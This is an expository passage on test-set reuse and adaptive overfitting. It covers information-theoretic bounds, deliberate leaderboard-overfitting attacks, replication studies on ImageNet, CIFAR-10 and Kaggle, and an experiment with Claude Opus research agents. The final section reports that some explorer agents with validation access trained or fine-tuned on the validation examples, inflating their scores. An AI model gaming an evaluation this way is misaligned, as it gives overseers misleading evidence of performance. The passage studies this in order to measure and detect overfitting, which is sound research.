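### Other kinds of feedback

Remark 3.2 in the same paper extends the theorem to any feedback that reveals a limited number of bits about the labels. If the answers amount to t bits, the bound holds with

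b = t · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)

The printed remark has t instead of t · ln 2, which is valid but larger than necessary. After 100 yes-or-no answers about a test set of 50,000 examples with 1,000 classes, the gap is at most 0.3 percentage points, compared with 2.7 from the older bound.

The theorem also extends to approximate max-information. If the answers have β-approximate max-information of t bits with the labels, the last term in b becomes ln(1/(δ − β)). For a differentially private answer with a privacy parameter of 0.01, this information is at most 8.9 bits on 50,000 test points when β is 0.01. With 1,000 classes, the gap is then at most 0.09 points.

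That answer would be of little use to a random guesser, though, because the server has to add noise with a scale of 0.2 percentage points to an accuracy of about 0.1%. Differential privacy requires this much noise no matter how rarely the model is right.

Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, adjust the noise to each query instead. Their algorithm calculates the variance s² of the query's values on the sample and adds Gaussian noise with a variance of

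max{ s²/t, k/n² }, where t = n · √(2 · ln(2k) / k)

For ten queries on a sample of 50,000 examples, the noise for a random guesser has a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points with two classes and 0.016 with 1,000. In both cases, the ten answers reveal at most 7.7 nats about the sample. If every query has the same variance as a random guess, the average size of the largest error is at most 2.5 percentage points with two classes and 0.16 with 1,000.

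Like other guarantees based on mutual information, this one bounds an average. The simplest way to turn it into a bound that holds with 90% probability makes it ten times as large. The method also helps with other low-variance queries. If two models disagree on only 2% of examples, the difference in their correctness has a standard deviation of at most 0.14, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip.

### Analysts who start with a good model

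Developers usually know far more than Theorem 3.1 assumes. A good ImageNet model is right on most photographs, and a model that is right half the time has the same variance as a coin toss, even with 1,000 classes. The sharper inequality therefore hardly narrowed the confidence interval that Bertran and colleagues calculated for an early ImageNet model with accuracy near 50%.

Feldman and colleagues suggest replacing n with the number of points that are hard to classify and m with the number of plausible labels for each. Suppose the analyst is certain of all but h labels, and each of the h hard points has r equally likely labels. The theorem then applies to the hard points alone. Multiplying its bound by h/n gives the largest likely increase in the overall score beyond what the analyst could have expected:

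2 · max{ √(bh/r) / n, b/n }, where b = k · ln(h + 1) + ln(1/δ)

Suppose 10,000 of the 50,000 test points are hard. After an analyst has seen ten accuracies, the bound on overfitting is 0.4 percentage points if all 1,000 labels remain plausible for each hard point, 1.2 if ten do, and 2.8 if only two do. Hoeffding's inequality lowers the last figure to 1.4. An analyst who has narrowed each hard point down to two labels can therefore inflate the score more than one who knows nothing about any of the 50,000 points, even though most of the labels are no longer in doubt.

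An analyst can use a trained model to narrow the choice of labels. Feldman and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50v2, whose top-ranked label was right for 75.1% of ImageNet's test photographs. The right label was among its top two for 85.3% and its top ten for 95.3%. An analyst who picks only from the top two can ignore the other 998 labels for each photograph, but cannot score above 85.3%. Considering the top ten raises that limit to 95.3% but makes it harder to find the right label through queries. If the right label were almost always among a model's top two, and both were equally likely to be right, a benchmark with 1,000 classes would offer little more protection against overfitting than one with two.

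The top two choices are rarely equally likely, however. When the right label was one of ResNet's top two, it was the first choice 88% of the time. One can allow for such differences by adding up variances. For each point, let p(1 − p) be the largest variance among the possible labels, where p is the probability that the analyst gives to a label, and let V be the total over all points. If the labels are independent, Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that takes variance into account, and the usual count of transcripts show that the score exceeds the analyst's expectation by at most

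√(2bV) / n + 2b / (3n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where b is again k · ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ). A point with two equally likely labels adds 0.25 to V, one with an 88% favourite adds at least 0.11, one with a 99% favourite adds 0.01 and one with 1,000 equally likely labels adds 0.001. Suppose the analyst is 99% sure of 40,000 labels and torn between two for each of the other 10,000. After ten accuracies, the bound is 1.8 points. If the 10,000 hard points had 1,000 equally likely labels each, it would be 0.7.

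The analyst's uncertainty about different points may not be independent. Suppose two class names mean nearly the same thing, and the analyst doesn't know which one the people who labelled the photographs preferred. The analyst could learn from a single accuracy which name to use for all such photographs, and the score could then rise by far more than the bound allows. But much of that increase would be real, because the same preference would apply to fresh photographs labelled by the same people.

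## How close deliberate overfitting comes to the bounds

An upper bound limits how large the gap can be, but it may be much larger than any gap that can occur. An attack, a procedure for overfitting a test set on purpose, shows that a gap of a given size is possible. If an attack produces an average gap of 3 points with 100 queries, no valid bound for 100 queries can be much lower than 3 points. If the best known attack produces a gap far below the bound, a better attack, a better proof or both may be possible.

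### The majority-vote attack

The simplest attack needs no model and no training data. The version below differs slightly from the original by Blum and Hardt. For a test set with two classes, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Submit k labellings of the test points, choosing every label by coin flip.
2. Reverse all the labels in any labelling that scored below 50%.
3. Predict, for each test point, the label that most of the k labellings now give it.

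The second step uses no queries, because reversing a labelling that scores 49.3% gives one that scores 50.7%. If the organiser hides the test points, the attacker can submit programs that calculate an arbitrary but fixed label from each input.

With 10,000 test points, a random labelling typically scores about half a percentage point away from 50%. After the reversals, every labelling scores at least 50%, and the average is 50.4%. With n test points, the average score is 1/√(2πn) above one half.

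Now take a single test point. Each of the k labellings casts a vote that is right slightly more than half the time. Feldman and colleagues show that the votes on one point are independent once the scores are known. The number of right votes therefore exceeds k/2 by k/√(2πn) on average, and its standard deviation is about √k/2. Dividing the first figure by the second gives √(2k/(πn)), the number of standard deviations by which the vote leans towards the right label. For a small lean, the majority's chance of being right rises above one half by the lean times 1/√(2π), the height of the normal curve at its centre. The result is

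gap ≈ (1/π) · √(k/n)

With 100 queries on 10,000 points, the lean is 0.08 standard deviations. The final model scores about 53.2% on the test set and 50% on fresh examples, a gap of 3.2 percentage points.

Blum and Hardt discard the labellings that score below 50% instead of reversing them. That wastes half the queries and lowers the gap to about 2.3 points. Feldman and colleagues give more weight to labellings whose scores lie further from 50%, which raises the gap to about 4.0 points, or 0.4 · √(k/n) in general.

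Blum and Hardt ran a simulation with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. When the leaderboard rounded scores to five decimal places, the final submission scored far better than 50% on the public labels but close to 50% on the other 8,000. They then attacked the Ladder, which shows a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far. They changed the attack to combine only the labellings that set a record, since the others revealed nothing useful. The Ladder's error was no larger than expected from the luckiest of k random labellings. Records soon become rare: even if every small improvement counted, 1,000 random labellings would set only seven or eight on average. Allouah and Duchi adapted the same attack to leaderboards with several criteria, where many more submissions can set a record.

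### Comparing the attack with the transcript bound

For 100 exact accuracies from 10,000 points, the transcript bound is 21.5 points, nearly seven times the gap from the majority vote. Leaving out the small term for the failure probability, the bound is

√( ln(n + 1) / 2 ) · √(k/n)

The bound and the overfitting achieved by the attack both grow as √k, where k is the number of queries, so their ratio doesn't depend on k. The ratio depends on the number of test points, n, only through the square root of a logarithm. The bound is 6.7 times the attack's overfitting for 10,000 test points and 8.3 times for a million. Since the attack achieves √k growth, no proof can reduce the bound's growth to, say, the cube root of k, at least for exact scores.

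The remaining factor still matters when choosing a query limit. With 10,000 test points, the transcript bound guarantees a gap below 5 points only for up to five queries. The weighted vote needs about 160 queries to reach an average gap of 5 points. The true limit lies between these two numbers.

The logarithm can't be removed for every k. Feldman and colleagues cite a 1963 result by Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi that implies an attacker can recover all n labels of a two-class test set from on the order of n/log n accuracies. In 2009, Nader Bshouty found an efficient way to do so. If the largest possible gap were always of order √(k/n), a perfect score would instead take on the order of n queries. The transcript bound has the right order for a perfect score, because recovering 10,000 labels means learning 10,000 bits, which takes at least 753 accuracies.

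At the other extreme, when the attacker makes only one query, the bound doesn't need the logarithm. Acharya and Suresh analyse an attacker who predicts class 1 for every test point. The attacker keeps that prediction if it scores at least as well as guessing and switches to class 2 if it doesn't. With two classes and 50,000 test points, the average gap is 0.18 percentage points, close to their upper limit of 0.22.

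### Voting among many labels

With m classes, a wrong answer no longer reveals the right one, so the attacker can't simply reverse a bad labelling. Feldman and colleagues instead calculate how well each possible label explains the scores. Their attacker submits k random labellings and receives the accuracies α₁, …, α_k. Given the score αⱼ, labelling j has a probability of αⱼ of being right on any particular point, and a probability of (1 − αⱼ)/(m − 1) of giving it any particular wrong label. For each point, the attacker therefore takes every candidate label and multiplies

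- αⱼ for each labelling that gave the point this label, and
- (1 − αⱼ)/(m − 1) for each labelling that gave it another label.

The attacker predicts the label with the largest product. Taking logarithms turns this rule into a weighted vote, in which labelling j supports its own label with weight

ln( αⱼ · (m − 1) / (1 − αⱼ) )

The weight is positive if the labelling did better than random guessing and negative if it did worse. An attacker who already thinks some labels are more likely than others can multiply each product by the label's prior probability.

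Feldman and colleagues call an attack point-wise if it decides the label of each point separately, using only the labels that the queries gave to that point and the scores. They prove that their rule is the best point-wise way to use random labellings, and that the resulting gap is at least of order

√( k / (m²n) )

provided that k is at least of order ln n + m · ln m. Their upper bound, ignoring logarithms, is √(k/(mn)) when there are few queries. The two rates differ by a factor of √m, or about 32 for 1,000 classes. In terms of queries, the question was whether reaching a given gap takes m times as many queries as m grows, or m² times as many.

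Simulations didn't settle this. On a test set of 100,000 random labels, the number of queries the point-wise attack needed to reach a fixed gap grew roughly as m to the power of 1.2 or 1.3. Feldman and colleagues conjectured that their analysis gives the right rate for this attack, but that leaves open whether another kind of attack could do better.

### How blocks of identical guesses close the difference

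Acharya and Suresh found a better attack that replaces independent guesses with a fixed sequence of queries. They divide the test points into k − 1 blocks of roughly equal size and use only two of the m labels. The first query predicts label 2 everywhere, and each later query switches one more block to label 1. If the score rises when a block changes from 2 to 1, that block contains more 1s than 2s. The final model gives each block whichever of the two labels is more common there.

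Suppose a block has s points. It contains about s/m points with each label, and the numbers of 1s and 2s typically differ by about √(2s/m). Choosing the more common label gains half of that difference, which is √(s/(πm)) right answers on average. Adding up the blocks gives

gap ≈ √( (k − 1) / (πmn) )

Acharya and Suresh prove that the gap is at least ⅛ · √(k/(mn)) for up to 1 + n/(2m) queries. This has the same order as the upper bound, apart from the logarithm. The number of queries needed to reach a given small gap therefore grows in proportion to m. With two classes, the block attack does as well as the weighted vote, giving a 4.0-point gap for 100 queries on 10,000 test points.

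The table compares the approximate gap from this attack with the sharpest upper bound for ten accuracies measured on 50,000 test points. The attack figures are averages, the bounds hold with 95% probability, and both are in percentage points.

| Classes | Block attack | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

The attack reaches between a sixth and a twelfth of the bound, and the overfitting gap that the best known kind of attack produces also shrinks as the number of classes grows. The protection from having many classes therefore isn't a product of a loose proof.

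### Recovering part of the test set exactly

Learning particular labels becomes worthwhile when an attacker can make many queries. Feldman and colleagues describe a reconstruction attack that resembles the board game Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden sequence of colours and learns how many positions are right. The attacker picks t of the n test points. Every query gives random labels to these t points and the same fixed label to all the others. The fixed labels add the same unknown number of right answers to every score, so only the t chosen points can make the scores differ.

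With enough queries, only one labelling of the t points fits the scores. The attacker finds it by trying every possible labelling, submits it and guesses the remaining labels. The gap is at least of order

k · ln(k/m) / (n · ln m)

which is about one extra right answer per query, ignoring logarithms. The upper bound has the same order once k exceeds n/m. However, the attacker must know the test points to hold most of them fixed, and the search is hopeless at any realistic size. Even 100 points with ten classes have 10¹⁰⁰ possible labellings.

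Acharya and Suresh replaced the search with a short calculation. Their queries are nearly the same, but each of the t points receives every label equally often over the k queries. To predict a point's label, the attacker computes the average score of the queries that gave the point each possible label, then picks the label with the highest average. Random guesses on the other t − 1 points add noise to these averages. Setting t to about k/(9 · ln m) keeps the noise small enough for each prediction to be right with probability at least 3/4. The gap is then at least k/(36n · ln m).

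This proof determines the rate but guarantees little overfitting at ordinary sizes. With ten classes, 50,000 test points and 5,000 queries, it covers about 240 of the test points and guarantees a gap of 0.3 percentage points, whereas the block attack gains about 4 percentage points with half as many queries. The upper bound here is over 100 percentage points, so neither result constrains the worst case much.

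Both of Acharya and Suresh's attacks also work when the test points are hidden, as long as no two are identical. The attacker randomly assigns every possible input to a block, or to the set of points to be recovered. In both attacks, the attacker can choose every query before seeing any scores, and only the final model depends on the scores. A single adaptive step can therefore overfit as much as any sequence of adaptive queries, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Limiting how often developers may respond to scores wouldn't help if they could still collect many scores and respond once.

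### Attacking ImageNet with a trained model

These attacks start from random guesses, but a real attacker could start from a good model. Feldman and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with their ResNet-50v2 classifier, whose accuracy was 75.1% before the attack. They kept only its scores for each class on each photograph. They ran the point-wise attack in three ways, with 5,200 queries each time, and averaged the results over ten runs.

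In the first version, the attacker used the classifier's probabilities as prior beliefs. Each query still chose labels at random from 1,000, so it labeled only about 50 photographs correctly and revealed little. Accuracy rose by 0.42 points.

The second version kept the classifier's answers for the 40,000 photographs where it was most confident and attacked only the other 10,000. It could no longer correct confident mistakes, but it concentrated the queries on the labels in doubt. The gain increased to 1.44 points.

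The third version also limited the choice for each of the 10,000 photographs to the classifier's top two labels, which made the problem almost a two-class one. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points.

If one of the two labels were always right and both were equally likely, a rough calculation puts the weighted vote at about 76% correct on the 10,000 photographs instead of 50%, which would add 5.3 points to the overall score. The actual gain was smaller because the top two labels don't always include the right one, and the first choice is usually better than the second, which leaves less to gain.

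The upper bounds give no useful limit for this experiment. For an analyst without prior knowledge, the multiclass bound after 5,200 accuracies is 225 points, and applying it only to the 10,000 hard photographs lowers it to 192. In the third version, the classifier itself sets a more useful limit, because choosing between its top two labels can't raise the score by more than 10.2 points.

The experiment measures one practical attack, so its 3.0 points are a lower limit on the harm that 5,200 queries can do. Choosing between two labels for each of 10,000 photographs takes 10,000 bits, and 5,200 accuracies can carry about 81,000. The results by Erdős, Rényi and Bshouty suggest that an attacker who decodes the labels jointly could recover far more of them than a point-wise vote does.

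### Limits on any efficient server

All of these attacks rely on exact or nearly exact scores. An organiser who adds noise to the scores can answer on the order of n² adaptive queries before the error becomes large. Two papers examine whether a better method could answer many more. In their setting, the analyst can request the population average of any yes-or-no property of an example, and every answer must be within a small fixed distance of the true value.

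*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient server can answer slightly more than n³ such queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to order n², which a server can already reach by adding noise to its answers. Both results assume, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse.

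The proofs describe an attack that defeats every efficient server. The analyst creates a population of numbered members, each with a secret encryption key. Each example is a member's number and key. For each query, the analyst chooses a 0 or 1 for every member and encrypts it with that member's key. The server can read the values only for the n members in its sample, so it has to base its answer on those.

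Accurate answers tend to follow the values of the members in the sample. The analyst concludes that members whose values agree with the answers unusually often are in the sample, and excludes them from later queries. Film companies can trace pirates in a similar way by giving each customer a copy with slightly different watermarks. Once the analyst has found nearly the whole sample, the server has almost no data left, and the analyst can easily find a query that the server answers wrongly. Hardt and Ullman needed about n² queries to find each member, whereas Steinke and Ullman's code finds them all with order n² queries in total.

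This attack works only if the data has enough dimensions. If examples consist of only a few yes-or-no attributes, a large sample closely resembles the population, and the server can answer every query from the sample. If the number of attributes is of order n² or more, the same limit applies even to a server with unlimited computing power, and the proof needs no cryptographic assumption. Hardt and Ullman give genetic studies as a real example of such data, with hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome.

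These results limit the number of queries, but the sample a server needs also depends on its error. A server that adds noise needs a sample of order √k/α² to answer k queries with an error of at most α, while Steinke and Ullman's code implies only that a sample of at least order √k/α is necessary. At an error of 5 points (α = 0.05), these differ by a factor of 20. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) narrows this gap to a factor of log(1/α) for servers that meet an additional accuracy condition.

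The analyst in this attack already knows the whole population, and so has no reason to ask a server about it. In *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023) removed this advantage. In their version, one party creates the population and another asks the queries, and the two can't communicate. Every example includes a public key, which the analyst learns through ordinary queries and then uses to encrypt values that only the intended members of the population can decrypt. The limit is still of order n², but the proof requires public-key cryptography, a stronger assumption. Nissim and colleagues show that any attack with this structure requires it. Attacks of this type therefore can't rule out a server with unlimited computing power that answers far more queries from an analyst who starts out knowing no more about the population than the server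 does.

### Why rounding can't replace noise

A server also needs randomness to reach n² queries. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic server fail after on the order of n · log n queries. They obtained the general proof with ChatGPT.

Their analyst keeps a list of every sample consistent with the answers so far. Since the server uses no randomness, the analyst can calculate its answer to a query for each sample on the list. The analyst then looks for a query that splits the list, so that any answer rules out a fixed share of it. In a simple case, examples are numbers from 1 to N and the analyst asks what share of the population is at most j. As j rises from 0 to N, an accurate server's answers must rise from about 0 to about 1. If the server's answer depends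 only on the query's values on its sample, raising j by one can change the answer only for samples that contain the new j, which are a small minority. So at some j, the server must give low answers for a large share of the samples and high answers for another large share. After enough such queries only the true sample remains, and the analyst can ask a question that overfits it completely.

A server that rounds its answers to a fixed precision uses no randomness, and counting transcripts shows that it can stay accurate for a number of adaptive queries proportional to n. Cohen and colleagues' result implies that no other rule without randomness can stay accurate against every analyst for many more queries. A few random choices don't help much either, because a server with r random bits still fails after order n · log n + r queries. If analysts have limited computing power, though, a server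 can extract a few random bits from the sample and expand them with standard cryptographic methods, which again allows order n² queries.

### Attackers and ordinary developers

These attacks don't show that ordinary developers overfit this much. Populations full of encryption keys don't occur in practice, and Feldman and colleagues think a well-intentioned practitioner is unlikely to carry out their ImageNet attack by accident. How analysts use the scores can matter more than how many they get. If an analyst submits 5,000 random labellings of 10,000 two-class points, keeping the highest-scoring one gives a gap of about 1.8 percentage points, while combining them all in a weighted vote gives a gap of about 26.

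Many developers do something similar to the majority vote when they train several versions of a network from different random starting points and combine them by voting. A developer who trained 100 versions and combined only those with above-average test scores would be carrying out Blum and Hardt's attack. But such versions agree on most inputs. Suppose they differ on only 200 of 10,000 test points, where each version's answer is as good as a coin flip. The vote then inflates the score by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for 100 labellings that are random everywhere.

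## Estimating how much information real model development uses

Worst-case bounds become useless long before researchers stop using a benchmark. After 5,000 exact accuracies have been reported, the transcript bound on overfitting to ImageNet's 50,000 test images is 74 percentage points. Deliberate attacks show that an analyst with about that many scores can gain at least 3 points by overfitting. Neither figure measures how much ordinary developers overfit, so researchers have studied this by scoring existing models on fresh data.

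### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They drew candidate images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. They then scored a decade's worth of models on the old and new images.

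Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Such a drop has three possible sources:

old score − new score = gap on the old test set + difference in true accuracy between the old and new populations + sampling error in the new score

Sampling error is only about one point for test sets of this size. To separate the other two sources, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. The newer models lost the least accuracy, even though their developers had more earlier scores to learn from. If overfitting had caused the drop, these models should have lost the most. On ImageNet, AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model on the old images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The gap between them grew from 26.4 points on the old images to 28.2 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, each extra point on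 the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues think the new images are slightly harder. They asked crowd workers to pick out the images that showed a given class, then built three versions of the new ImageNet test set according to how often workers picked each image. Compared with the original images, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the version with the most often picked images, 3.2 points lower on a middle version and 11.8 points lower on the main one. All the images in these versions had correct labels. But how often workers picked an image can't be the whole explanation, because they picked the original images about as often as those in the main version.

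The comparison can't detect overfitting that inflates all the scores by the same amount, because newer models would still keep their lead. Recht and colleagues note that ruling this out would probably take a new test set from exactly the same population as the old one.

*Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) describes a similar study of SQuAD, a benchmark in which models answer questions about Wikipedia articles. Developers had used its test set heavily for more than five years, but a newly collected test set showed no evidence of overfitting from reuse.

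### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of harder images because Kaggle usually splits one pool of test examples at random into public and private parts. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

They studied the 34 competitions scored by accuracy in most detail. In most of them, public and private accuracy differed by less than 2 points on average, and public scores did not tend to be higher. Five competitions had larger differences, but four of those had very small test sets or data from only a few people, and the fifth had a split that wasn't properly random. The most popular competition received 35,247 submissions and had 249,344 public test examples. The transcript bound for that many reported accuracies exceeds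 90 points, but the competition's public and private scores were nearly identical.

The top 10% of submissions, which contestants had probably tuned most, showed slightly more sign of overfitting. Public scores were about a point higher than private scores in one large competition and about a point lower in another. Large differences between the two scores were also more common than a random split would produce, especially among the top submissions. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that mild overfitting may have occurred, and suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

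Contestants could see the unlabelled test points. Roelofs and colleagues' method would miss overfitting to those points, because such overfitting raises both scores. They mention this possibility and assume it was rare.

Individual teams do sometimes overfit a leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson that drew almost 2,000 participants. The team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth. It had adjusted its model's parameters semi-automatically to raise the public score, and its results had a sharp peak on the public data that didn't appear on the private data.

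Later work has found the same mix of mild and occasionally serious effects. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally rise together over a competition, though both vary considerably. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed large collections of automated searches for training settings, such as the learning rate. They define overtuning as picking settings that score better on validation data but do worse on new data. According to a summary by Bertran and colleagues, overtuning was common and usually mild, but sometimes severe enough that the default settings would have been better.

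### Describing the final model instead of the answers

A transcript count includes every answer the analyst received, even those that had no influence on the final model. Suppose a developer sees 1,000 accuracies on a test set of 10,000 examples while tuning a network, and ends up with a recipe of 20 settings, each chosen from a list of eight. The accuracies can carry 13,288 bits, but naming the recipe takes only 60. If the lists don't depend on the test set, a union bound over all 2⁶⁰ recipes limits the final model's gap to 4.8 points, compared with 67.9 from the transcript count.

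The bound holds no matter how the developer found the recipe. Even a developer who had read every test label could hardly overfit more by choosing from the same lists.

The hard part is drawing up lists that don't depend on the test set. A list written after years of research on a benchmark may include a technique only because it raised scores on that benchmark. The technique's presence on the list then carries information about the test set that is not included in the 60 bits.

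### Rip van Winkle's Razor

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, address this problem with an imaginary referee, named after a character in an American story who sleeps for twenty years. The referee is an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created, and so knows everything anyone knew about machine learning then and nothing discovered since. A model's description length is the smallest number of bits from which this referee could reproduce the result.

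The description can be short because the referee is an expert, but it must explain any technique it uses that was developed after the referee fell asleep. For ImageNet, the referee fell asleep in 2012 and would understand an instruction to train with momentum, an optimisation technique that was already well known. The description has to define batch normalisation in full, because this method of rescaling the values inside a network came later and may owe its popularity partly to ImageNet scores.

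Arora and Zhang convert a formula into bits by drawing it as a graph of variables and operations. The graph for batch normalisation has 12 nodes, so 4 bits are enough to number each one. Recording its 12 connections takes 60 bits, and specifying the operations and one constant takes 33 more, for a total of roughly 100. They describe a network's layers in the same way. For English text, they try counting one bit per character, based on how predictable written English is. They also try ten bits per word, assuming a vocabulary of 875 words would be enough, a number they take from a simplified English for aircraft maintenance manuals.

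Let p̂ be the model's error rate on n test examples and b its description length. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ p̂ + √( 2 · ln 2 · p(1 − p) · (b + log₂(C/δ)) / n )

where C is the longest description allowed and p is the error rate at which the two sides are equal. The factor p(1 − p) makes the bound tighter for accurate models. The term log₂(C/δ), which is 16.6 bits in their examples, allows for the failure probability and for not knowing the description's length in advance.

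They applied the theorem to two ImageNet models, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264. Both inherited parts of their training procedure from AlexNet, whose designers may have developed it without using the 2012 test set. If so, the referee can know about AlexNet, and the description can leave those parts out. The table gives results with and without this assumption. The results are for top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the model's five best guesses. In each range, the first figure measures the description's English text by the character and the second by the word.

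| Model | Does the referee know AlexNet? | Description length, in bits | Bound on the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Yes | 426–556 | 2.9–3.4 |
| ResNet-152 | No | 729–1,032 | 4.0–5.0 |
| DenseNet-264 | Yes | 362–454 | 2.8–3.2 |
| DenseNet-264 | No | 741–980 | 4.3–5.1 |

The shortest description of ResNet-152 has about as many bits as 27 exact accuracies on 50,000 images, and researchers have seen far more accuracies than that. Every bound in the table is smaller than the 8.2-point average drop in top-5 accuracy on the main new test set of Recht and colleagues. If the estimates are right, overfitting can't explain the whole drop for models like these.

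The method's weakness is that the referee doesn't exist, so someone has to decide what the referee would know. Arora and Zhang acknowledge that the description's length depends on this choice. They chose the referee's vocabulary, with its 25 mathematical operations and ten types of network layer, years after researchers had learned what works on ImageNet. They also leave the full list of 875 words to future work. The rate of one bit per character is an estimate for English in general, but the theorem requires an actual code for the specific text. Nobody has checked whether an expert from 2012 could build ResNet-152 from these instructions.

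The bound grows roughly with the square root of the description's length, so an error in the bit count changes it less than proportionally. Going from 426 bits to 1,032 raises the bound for ResNet-152 from 2.9 points to 5.0. Giving the referee knowledge that came from the test set would be a more serious error, because the theorem would then not apply, however many bits were added to the description.

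### Testing the idea with research agents

An AI agent can take the place of the imaginary referee. A new copy of an agent starts with no memory of an earlier run, whereas a human researcher can't forget the validation scores they have seen. Bertran and colleagues used copies of Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, as the agents in an experiment testing whether good strategies fit into short descriptions.

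The first agent, the explorer, edited a training program, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set, which served as the reused test set. It repeated this up to several hundred times. Each time the score reached a new best, a second agent read the explorer's records and condensed the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Other agents could check the prompt for missing details before it was final. The last agent, the reproducer, received only the prompt, the training data and some starter code. It wrote its own training program and trained a new model without access to the validation set.

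A prompt for CIFAR-10 starts with "VGG-style CNN with BatchNorm, channels 32,32,64,64", which gives the type of network and its size, and then lists a few training settings. An agent familiar with machine learning can fill in the rest.

The researchers ran the experiment on eight datasets, with tasks that included predicting income from census records, judging the tone of film reviews, classifying photographs, generating images, modelling language and predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The explorers reached 41 new best scores. With 32 tokens, the reproducer matched 38 of them, and doubling the tokens to 64 didn't increase that count. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10.

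The reproducer matched the explorer if its result was no more than 5% worse in relative terms. If the explorer scored 94%, for example, the reproducer needed at least 89.3%. The test can therefore show that a short prompt is enough to reproduce most of a strategy's success, but it can't rule out a few points of overfitting. Separate holdout data, which the explorers never saw, provides better evidence on that. The explorers' validation and holdout results were close on all eight datasets.

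In a more detailed test on language modelling, the explorer made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. Five reproducers tried the strategy at each of several prompt lengths, from 64 tokens down to four. Performance held up at 16 tokens but fell sharply at eight, when the prompt no longer had room for details such as the batch size.

### What 32 tokens guarantee

If a prompt has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, there are at most Vᴮ⁺¹ possible prompts, counting the shorter ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of the reproducer's model is therefore at most

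√( ((B + 1) · ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

For 32 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the first term is 33 × 11.5 = 380, which corresponds to 548 bits. That is close to the 556 bits in one of Arora and Zhang's estimates for ResNet-152. With a failure probability of 0.05, the bound is 19.6 points for 5,000 validation examples and 6.2 points for 50,000.

The smaller validation sets in the experiment had 5,000 examples, so the guarantee for them is weak. For a model that scores 94%, the sharper inequality that accounts for accuracy lowers the bound from 19.6 points to 13.7. This is still much larger than any overfitting the experiment found in normal use.

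The count is high because it treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely, although nearly all such strings are nonsense. A code that gave shorter descriptions to more plausible prompts would lower the count. If it used four bits per token, a 32-token prompt would take 128 bits and the bound for 5,000 examples would be 9.6 points. A language model independent of the validation set could supply the probabilities for such a code. Bertran and colleagues leave open how to build such a code for prompts of this kind.

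### One bit of feedback per model

The researchers also limited what the explorer could learn. In this version, the explorer submitted up to 50 models, and the server reported only whether each one had beaten the best so far. Unlike Blum and Hardt's Ladder, the server never displayed a score. It stopped after seven improvements, counting the first model as an improvement.

By the seventh improvement, the explorer's transcript is one of at most C(49, 6), or about 14 million, possibilities, which takes 24 bits to record. With one-bit answers, the bound after seven improvements is 4.7 points, and it also holds for every earlier improvement. Fifty exact accuracies on 5,000 examples could carry 614 bits, which would give a bound of 20.7 points.

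On all eight datasets, the explorers did as well on the holdout data with one-bit answers as with full scores, or slightly better. The agents apparently needed little of the extra information in the exact scores. Bertran and colleagues suggest that agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

For the five classification tasks, they calculated intervals that contain the true accuracy of every improved model with 95% probability. The table gives the results from the sharper inequality for the last improvement on each task. The margin is the distance from the score to the farther end of the interval.

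| Task | Validation examples | Improvements | Final score, in per cent | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 7 | 74.9 | 2.1 |
| Income | 50,000 | 7 | 81.9 | 1.2 |
| Film reviews | 20,000 | 4 | 94.3 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 7 | 66.0 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7 | 93.9 | 2.5 |

The validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points. The margins are also small enough to confirm real progress. On ImageNet, the first model scored about 50% with a margin of roughly one point, so its interval doesn't overlap the final model's.

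### When the explorer overfits on purpose

If a high score comes from quirks of the validation set, a short prompt shouldn't be enough to reproduce it. Bertran and colleagues tested this prediction on the explorers that had direct access to the validation examples. Some had mixed the examples into the training set, and others had fine-tuned a finished model on them. Of their 102 results, 38 passed the 10% threshold for overfitting.

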